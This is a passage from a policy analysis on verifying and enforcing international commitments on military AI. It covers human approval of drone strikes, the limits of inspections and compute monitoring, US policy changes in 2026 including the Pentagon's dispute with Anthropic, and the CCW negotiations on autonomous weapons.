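Suppose a country has promised that a person will approve every drone strike. This is a more precise version of the understanding on human involvement that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026. The country has two versions, or builds, of the software for its small attack drones. With the approval build, a drone finds a target, sends a picture to an operator and waits for permission. With the autonomous build, it strikes as soon as the software's confidence score is high enough.

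Satellite images can show how many drones are at an airfield, but not which software they run. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a vehicle's sensors may be visible when its algorithm is not. Even an inspector who took a drone apart would find the same camera, chip, warhead and radio with or without the autonomous software. The autonomous version still needs the radio to receive orders and send back video.

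Footage of a drone hitting a truck would not show whether a person had approved the attack. If the drone attacked while an enemy was jamming its radio, that would suggest autonomy, but the operator might have approved the target before losing contact. If a captured drone's memory survived, it could show whether a person approved the target, but only for that drone.

Inspectors could tell the builds apart by reading the code, but the country could install the autonomous build after they left. Installing software is far quicker than building a missile. Lamberth and Scharre consider two remedies. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors whenever the software changed, or engineers could build the permitted behaviour into hardware that nobody can rewrite. The alert would require permanent access to another country's weapons, and an innocent update on the eve of a war could look like cheating.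 Fixed hardware would avoid such false alarms, but the army could not easily correct a fault in it.

Restraint weakens when violations take longer to discover, as the repeated game showed. Here, a violation could go undiscovered until the autonomous build was used in a war.

### Why states refuse the inspections that would help

A state can prove that it is complying with an arms control agreement by letting inspectors in, so fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the difficulty is what else the inspectors would see. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack or to win an arms race. When no level of monitoring does both, the two sides cannot make a deal.

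Their model has one state that could arm secretly and another that watches it. In slightly simplified notation, the first state keeps its promise if

d[p + t(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − c.

p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, t is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and c is the cost of trying. G is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. S is the deal's total benefit to both sides, and d is the discount factor, as before.

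With illustrative values of d = 0.95, S = 2, G = 10 and c = 0.1, a 16 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a secret effort that has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the chance of detection has to be 93 per cent. A country that already has the autonomous software on a server can cheat much faster than one that has to build a battleship, so it needs much closer monitoring.

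Between the world wars, governments could check limits on battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build, mostly in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. Small breaches of the tonnage limits were harder to detect, but governments thought they mattered little. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, because reservists and civilian factories could quickly support a war. Britain had seen such inspections in defeated Germany and believed they worked, but refused them for itself because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material were.

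A more recent example is Iraq, which in the 1990s obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that both concealed weapons programmes and protected him. Its fear of spying was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after limiting inspectors' access and finding ways to protect secrets about other missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites.

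For the drones, the trade-off looks severe. To confirm that a drone has the approval build, inspectors would have to examine the software that finds and selects targets. They might learn which vehicles it recognises, what confuses it and how it behaves under jamming, which would help an enemy design decoys. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Lamberth and Scharre hope for methods that could verify what software does without revealing the software. Either might help, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors or the method, which Iraq's experience gives them reason to doubt.

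Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials said they feared. This is good evidence that the trade-off influenced negotiations, but weaker evidence that the states would have disarmed without it. Lamberth and Scharre give more weight to military value and note that states rarely give up weapons they find very useful. An army that wants drones to keep working when an enemy jams their radios has both reasons to refuse.

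### Technology with many civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It assesses how easily outsiders could tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy used it. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who sees one system learns about many others.

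| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and armoured vehicles: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since about 1970: a "dead zone" |

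The Biological Weapons Convention was the only arms control agreement states reached on the five technologies in the dead zone, and it had serious verification problems. Satellites moved into the zone as they changed. In the 1960s, American intelligence could distinguish scientific satellites from orbital weapons well enough for a treaty without inspections. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and several rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

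Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. This is a forecast, because AI was not among the 24 technologies in their study, which excluded those that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance. Five cases are also too few to support a firm rule. But the reasoning fits the drone example well. Software that recognises vehicles could run on a police camera, a missile or an air-defence system, and letting a foreign inspector study one of them could expose the others.

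Their scheme also does not cover how to tell the two builds apart. Both are plainly military, so an inspector who could tell a weapon from a farm drone would still not know whether the weapon waits for approval.

### What outsiders could check

| Check, from least to most intrusive | What it would show | What it would miss | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policies and weapons reviews | The rules a state sets itself and who must approve a weapon | Secret exceptions and daily practice | Available now |
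| Incident reports | Failures that a state admits | Failures it hides, and everything that went as planned | Early: the 2026 REAIM text recommends setting up reporting |
| Notifications and exchanges on testing | That a trial took place and, if observers attend, how one build behaved | The software a weapon carries later | Long used for missiles, new for AI |
| Logs kept for later inquiry | Who approved a strike, when, and with which build | Flights that nobody logged | Proposals and early designs |
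| Monitoring of large computing sites | Where a site is, how big it is and perhaps what its chips are doing | Small models and the software on a weapon | Finding big sites works; checking their work is mostly experimental |

States could publish policies immediately, but the explosive weapons declaration has shown how little a policy may reveal about operations. Weapons reviews would be more informative if governments published how many designs their reviewers had rejected or sent back. These figures would reveal few technical secrets and would indicate whether the reviews ever stop anything, though a low number could result from careful engineering or lax reviewing.

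States have a reason not to report incidents, because those that do look worse than those that stay silent. Members of the supplier arrangements often failed to report even the export licences they had refused, which were much less embarrassing than a drone attacking the wrong vehicle. Armed forces might report more incidents if they could do so confidentially, but the public would not see those reports.

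Notifications and exchanges are most useful where others can see the behaviour they cover. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, inspired by the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It could set rules on how an uncrewed ship behaves near other ships and how it signals before using force. A nearby captain would not need to know anything about the ship's code to see whether it followed the rules. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) also point to confidence-building measures, since it may be too early to limit military AI.

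Visits to weapons factories would be more intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production sites could be ready in two to four years, but expects a lack of political will and the loss of privacy to be large barriers. These inspections would look for particularly powerful new weapons, and would not reveal which version of the software an army installed on a drone after it left the factory.

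In the drone example, logs are the most promising check because they would record the approval itself. Each drone could store the time of the request, the operator's answer and its software version. The country would keep the log secret but give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. After a disputed strike, investigators could ask for the log and check it against the fingerprint. They could not check a drone that never produced a log, and the country could refuse to hand one over, though a refusal would arouse suspicion.

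The technical designs closest to this are for data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record the data passing in and out of a group of linked AI chips so that others could verify it later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting devices attached to AI chips for use in drones and other military systems. It acknowledges that a country could stop the verification at any moment, but suggests that the arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind.

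### Watching the data centres

Researchers have studied how to check large computing sites much more than how to check weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that depend on people could start soonest, while many of the technical ones still have to be built or thoroughly tested.

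The largest computing sites are relatively easy to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

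Inspectors could visit a site once they knew where it was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now, but cites an earlier assessment that the strictest kind, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using chip export enforcement as a trial, for example by having auditors direct live video tours of data centres.

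Learning what the chips are doing is harder. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal undeclared training of an AI model. The method detected all 188 test episodes and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But this was a laboratory test with a single chip and a small model, and it relied on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour unless inspectors found a way to combine the signals.

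Even perfect monitoring of data centres would not reveal which version of its software a drone is running. Baker and colleagues limit their study to large-scale computing and note that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. Monitoring data centres could support a limit on training very large military models, but none of the political declarations contains such a limit.

### What nuclear inspectors could count

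Nuclear verification worked largely because it dealt with things inspectors could count or measure. Baker, who also led the later data-centre study, describes three kinds of verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the accounts on site. Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited weapons such as missiles, which each side counted by satellite and, under some treaties, in person. States detect nuclear tests with the sensor network described earlier.

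According to Fujimoto and Benz, the 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. The drone's two builds have no comparable physical difference. Researchers are trying to work out what AI models do by studying their internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

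The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build. Vaynman and Volpe cite American officials who were already planning inspections of civil nuclear plants in 1955, thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Early inspections focused on sites that states had declared, and inspectors repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite the inspections, which led governments to greatly strengthen the system. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to monitor each other in the 1970s, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and later extended those inspections to long-range missiles.

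Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of each system, and concludes that states could manage the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements if they prepared for them. This conclusion applies to training large models on thousands of specialised chips, which, like nuclear material, are physical, expensive and countable, but it does not extend to the software on a drone. The most useful lesson for military AI may be that weak systems came before strong ones. Exchanging test notices or incident reports would catch few cheats, but it would give officials procedures and contacts to build on.

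In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that compare nuclear and AI governance, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. Finding that a successful nuclear method would fail for AI can keep governments from copying it.

### Is a declaration worthless without verification?

States benefit from keeping many of the commitments in the US-led Political Declaration, even if nobody can check whether they do. An army wants its operators to understand their equipment and its weapons to hit the right targets, and it wants to be able to switch off a system that malfunctions. A crisis channel or a shared vocabulary for incidents also needs little verification, because each side can tell whether the other uses it.

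When a government keeps a promise that already serves its interests, that is weak evidence that the promise changed its behaviour. Such promises can still help a government that had not thought about the problem or had no model to copy. Self-interest also does not always ensure that a promise is kept. A defence ministry that favours rigorous testing in peacetime may skip some of it when soldiers need a new drone next month, and outsiders would probably not learn of this unless the drone failed in public.

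The pledge of human control over nuclear weapons is just as hard to check, but governments may be more likely to keep it than most pledges, because few leaders would want software to decide on a launch for them. They would be more tempted to allow it if they feared that an enemy's first strike could kill everyone authorised to order a response.

Some weapons bans have worked without formal inspections. Lamberth and Scharre mention the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, which require states to be open about destroying their stocks. But these weapons leave physical evidence when an army uses them, and many armies could manage without them. James Morrow, a political scientist whose work Lamberth and Scharre cite, studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint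 is rare".

The promise to have an operator approve every strike is the kind most likely to fail without verification. An army that keeps the promise is at a disadvantage when the enemy jams its radios, and it could break the promise without leaving much evidence. If it suspected its enemy of using software that strikes without approval, it would have a reason to install its own, even if the suspicion was wrong.

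States could instead promise something that others can see. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour rather than capabilities, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a ban on all small armed drones, whatever their software. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at the aircraft. Cold War treaties took a similar approach, banning whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But the ban would also cover drones that wait for an operator's approval, and armies that depend on them would be much less willing to accept it.

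## What have states done since endorsing the military AI declarations?

Public directives, contracts, budgets and laws since 2023 give little sign that the declarations on military AI have changed what endorsing states do. The United States had its main rules on autonomous weapons before it proposed the Political Declaration, and President Trump's 2026 memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite those rules does not mention the declaration. Britain issued detailed rules a year after endorsing, but they built on an older policy. No endorsing state seems to have cancelled or delayed an AI system because of a declaration.

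### American rules before the declaration

The Pentagon issued the current version of Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023, a few weeks before the United States proposed the declaration. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the directive's main requirements as testing and the ability of humans to intervene when a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Because these rules came first, American compliance with the declaration's measures on testing, senior oversight and safeguards is almost no evidence that the declaration had an effect.

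The directive is also more permissive than officials sometimes suggest. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the area and deciding to deploy a weapon, which may then find and attack targets on its own. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which normally means that a person selects the targets. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, points out that the directive does not require this.

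The directive is most likely to stop a weapon through its extra reviews by senior officials. But Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive's first version, that no weapon had yet needed such a review. Officials can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The Pentagon refused to discuss particular weapons when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them.

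The lack of reviews up to 2019 could mean that the rule discouraged developers from proposing weapons that would need review, or that its exceptions covered everything the armed forces wanted. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell which. The United States has not publicly reported rejecting any design under the policy, which it asked other states to copy.

### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took the order to mean that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

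A dispute over these terms with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a crisis the following month. Anthropic was one of four companies that had won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon about the model's use. The company was willing to adapt its rules but refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough for them.

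On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. The Pentagon contracted with OpenAI instead, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*. Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, which undid the injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service.

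The Pentagon did not break the declaration by rejecting Anthropic's limits, because none of the ten measures gives suppliers a say in how militaries use their products. The dispute also does not establish that the Pentagon wanted to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. As of April, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public case of the Pentagon using any leading AI model in such a weapon.

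In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had leverage because, like the suppliers behind India's civilian nuclear trade, it could withhold something a government wanted. But that leverage was limited because the Pentagon could buy from the company's competitors and punish it for refusing, which India could not do to its suppliers.

### The June memorandum and the missing directive

Trump signed the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds that the memorandum kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties from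 its Biden-era predecessor but dropped several layers of review before deployment.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, though it could have issued one without publicity.

The rewrite could weaken the directive by changing which weapons need a review, even if the review procedure stays the same. Analysts have mostly asked for clearer or broader definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for an update because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes classifying the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring some targeting tools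 under the rules for drones and missiles. A narrower definition would exempt more weapons from senior review.

Small Wars Journal suggested that the update might relax the rules for lower-risk systems while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones. That is too reassuring, because the 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop for lethal weapons. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first.

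Scharre (2026), of the think tank CNAS, calls it a "fallacy" to blame policies or ethical worries for the slow adoption of AI, and instead blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. If Scharre is right, loosening the directive will not speed up adoption much. But that would also mean the directive had not been holding much back, so a declaration modelled on American policy would be unlikely to restrain other armed forces that copied it.

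### Targeting doctrine and a command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that, according to internal documents, AI will play a larger role in future targeting. Life.ru is a Russian outlet with state funding, and its headline, that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets, goes further than its summary. A larger role could mean that software proposes more targets while officers still approve them.

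NOTUS reported that Claude helped American forces orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. At that pace, the declaration's measures on care and training matter a great deal, because an operator with only about a minute per target has little chance to notice a mistake.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to help the US armed forces adopt drones and robots faster. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a preparatory team will move decisions and money closer to front-line units and link those units with companies so that they can adapt quickly and repeatedly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command should begin operating by 1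 October. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The command is compatible with the declaration, which sets no limit on how many autonomous weapons a state may have. It could help with training, because the armed services are creating specialist careers in robotics. But senior oversight may suffer, because a review by officials in Washington is poorly suited to weapons that front-line units and engineers keep changing.

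### The ten measures after the American changes

The table compares American policy in 2026 with the declaration's ten measures. "Kept" describes the published policy, which may differ from what the armed forces do.

| Measure | Evidence from 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement principles | The June memorandum sets out its own, including reliability and accountability; the new directive may not repeat the older ones | Unknown |
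| B. Keep use lawful and consider AI for protecting civilians | The memorandum requires lawful use and mentions reducing harm to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm programme | Lawful use kept, civilian protection weakened |
| C. Senior oversight of high-consequence systems | The memorandum dropped layers of review for AI in general; the reviews of autonomous weapons depend on the rewrite | Weakened in general, unknown for weapons |
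| D. Minimise unintended bias | The memorandum bans "ideological bias", a different problem from software that misidentifies some groups more often | Unknown |
| E. Appropriate care | The 2023 directive requires it until a new version replaces it | Kept for now |
| F. Systems that defence personnel can audit | The memorandum asks for systems that personnel can monitor, but not for auditable methods or documentation | Unknown |
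| G. Training | The memorandum orders a curriculum that covers AI's limitations | Kept, perhaps strengthened |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | Suppliers have to accept any lawful use, though the memorandum still wants AI suited to its intended use | Weakened in contracts, unknown in design |
| I. Rigorous testing | The memorandum orders standard test methods, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds | Kept on paper, weaker if the cut goes through |
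| J. Safeguards against failure | The memorandum requires systems that people can monitor and correct | Kept |

Weakening these measures isn't a clear breach, because the Pentagon could drop several layers of review and still argue that the remaining oversight was enough. The measures it kept aren't good evidence that the declarations had an effect either, because they serve the Pentagon's own interests.

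The memorandum neither reaffirms nor renounces the declaration. Endorsing states promised to promote the ten measures abroad, but the memorandum gives the State Department only one diplomatic task, a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI. This and the end of the endorsing states' meetings in 2025 suggest that Washington has set the declaration aside without withdrawing from it.

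The declaration also seems to have played little part in the debate at home. On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to question the 90-day deadline. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Gallego warned of friendly fire, civilian deaths and the loss of access to foreign bases. DefenseScoop's account of the letter does not mention the declaration, even though more than fifty governments had endorsed it at Washington's invitation.

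### What Congress could require

American law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress more than the declaration asks states to tell the public. An act passed in 2023 gives the defence secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. A later act requires a yearly report until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. AGORA reproduces a further provision on notifying Congress when officials waive the directive's requirements. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, from the Center for Security Policy Studies, places that provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The same act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The notification and reporting duties give Congress information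 but do not stop the Pentagon from fielding a weapon.

On 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would go further, turning much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a means of stopping them and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

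The draft's rules on human judgment and nuclear weapons resemble passages that the United States cut from the declaration in 2023. The rules would be much harder to drop if they were written into law, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

Congress can also ask for evidence that a rival state could not request, because review by a committee with security clearance does not pose the dangers of a foreign inspection. After a disputed strike, the committee could read the targeting records to find out whether a person had approved the target.

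The draft still leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. It largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), but NOTUS notes that it does not specify what that judgment would involve. The House Armed Services Committee's version is looser. It directs the Pentagon to update its own policy and leaves most of the details to the department, though it does include a programme for reporting AI incidents.

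Neither version was law by late October. A Senate motion to take up the bill failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include strong rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Passing the bill would not guarantee compliance, as the cuts to the legally required civilian-harm programme showed, but the declaration does not even make anyone responsible for investigating breaches.

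Even if Congress adopts the Senate's rules, they will be weak evidence that the declaration had an effect. Liang attributes the senators' interest to unease about the administration's changes, while Bloomberg Law, in its headline, attributes it to fears raised by the Anthropic dispute. The draft resembles the declaration mainly because both draw on Directive 3000.09.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

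The declaration more plausibly had an effect in Britain, which endorsed it in November 2023. A year later, the British defence ministry issued Joint Service Publication 936, a set of rules on military AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and dates the current version to 13 November 2024.

Britain's 2024 rules followed the declaration, but they put into practice *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, a policy the ministry had published in 2022. That policy already included "meaningful human control" exercised through human involvement suited to the context, so Britain would probably have written similar rules without the declaration. As with the Danish manual's advice on schools, a citation or borrowed wording would be stronger evidence of influence than the date.

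NATO's principles are even less likely to be a result of the US declaration. The alliance adopted them in October 2021, more than a year before Washington proposed the declaration, and they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. NATO revised them in July 2024, after many of its members had endorsed the declaration. But the original principles had influenced the declaration, and most of these allies were repeating an earlier commitment when they endorsed it.

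Endorsing states have not converged on one standard for human involvement either. Australia and Britain both endorsed the declaration. Australia was not among the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons in a joint statement in September 2025, and The Cove describes its position as permissive and in line with those of the United States and Britain. The declaration was compatible with both Australia's position and that of the 42 states, because the United States had removed the declaration's line on human judgment before most governments joined.

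States with little or no earlier policy on military AI would be a fairer test than Britain. CNAS lists the Dominican Republic and Libya among the new endorsers in 2023, and earlier plans would be much less likely to explain a weapons review or training course there. Such states also had the most to gain from the endorsing states' meetings and planned working groups, where larger armed forces could have shared their methods. When the United States stopped the process, governments writing their first rules on military AI lost this help and the deadlines that regular conferences can provide.

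### China and the nuclear statement

China has not endorsed the US-led Political Declaration, but in A Coruña it called for constant human control of weapon systems, which is in one respect stricter than the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. This suggests that whether a state has endorsed the declaration is not a good guide to its policy.

However, official statements are weak evidence of what an army does, and the word "control" can be almost as vague as "appropriate judgment". The June memorandum accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but gives no examples. Chinese military research on AI for drones shows an interest in autonomy but does not establish that the army has fielded an autonomous drone or would let one attack without approval.

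Fear of China still affects American policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the rules must consider what adversaries are doing, because the United States will need to respond to their new weapons. The Center for Security Policy Studies warns that too much regulation could leave the country behind China. Both arguments can rest on suspicions about which weapons China has fielded, and the declaration provides no way to check whether those suspicions are correct.

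The United States and China came closest to a shared commitment in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi reached a broadly similar understanding on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. It covers far more decisions but sets a weaker standard, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

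The public part of the June memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it promises a classified annex. If the Senate draft became law, it would therefore do more than either understanding to secure human control on the American side. But the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so a president could keep full control of the decision to launch and still rely on software for the list of targets.

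## Would a treaty constrain states more?

A treaty would probably constrain states a little more than a declaration does, because it is harder to leave and usually needs a legislature's approval. But governments have secretly violated treaties and have left them when they felt threatened, and a treaty on military AI would be hard to reach. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two more years to draft a text on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be binding.

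### The CCW talks of 2026

The CCW is a framework to which its parties add protocols on particular weapons. They have adopted five, the latest in 2003 on unexploded and abandoned munitions. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol.

From 2024 to 2026 an expert group chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands worked to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes this mandate. In March the group's draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus in early September, after the United States and Russia had weakened it. By then more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

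On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The word "instrument" made it easier to vote yes, because it can mean a non-binding text as well as a treaty.

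Therefore, probably fewer than 163 states want a treaty, and estimates differ. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a figure of 130 from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. During the November conference, the same campaign counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one, according to Jurist, a legal news site. The campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all 98 as supporters, though some were only open to the idea.

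As an alternative, the United States had proposed in a working paper on 4 November that the expert group work for five more years towards a non-binding text. It argued that states could adopt and update such a text faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also said no one had shown a need for new prohibitions, since autonomy could make attacks more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians.

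The review conference opened on 16 November with a proposal from Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the delegates met informally all week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the last night. Løvold wants a treaty, but other reports describe the same result.

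A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Friday night, its supporters had retreated from a "protocol" to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft offered to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

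The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. The Swiss description is reasonable, because the old mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But any of the 128 parties can still block the result. The United States did not get the five years it wanted, but the text may still be non-binding, and the United States can veto anything stronger.

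### Has legal force restrained states before?

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which gathered 224 studies of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, while those on security, human rights, the conduct of war, the environment and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice that seemed likely to improve the results.

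This is discouraging for supporters of a treaty, but it doesn't favour declarations either. The studies estimate what treaties achieved compared with no treaty, not compared with a declaration on the same subject. An average across so many subjects is also a poor guide to the effect of a particular weapons ban. However, the treaties that worked seemed to do so by spreading norms among governments, not through slower legal processes. Declarations can spread norms too, so this finding helps the case for them.

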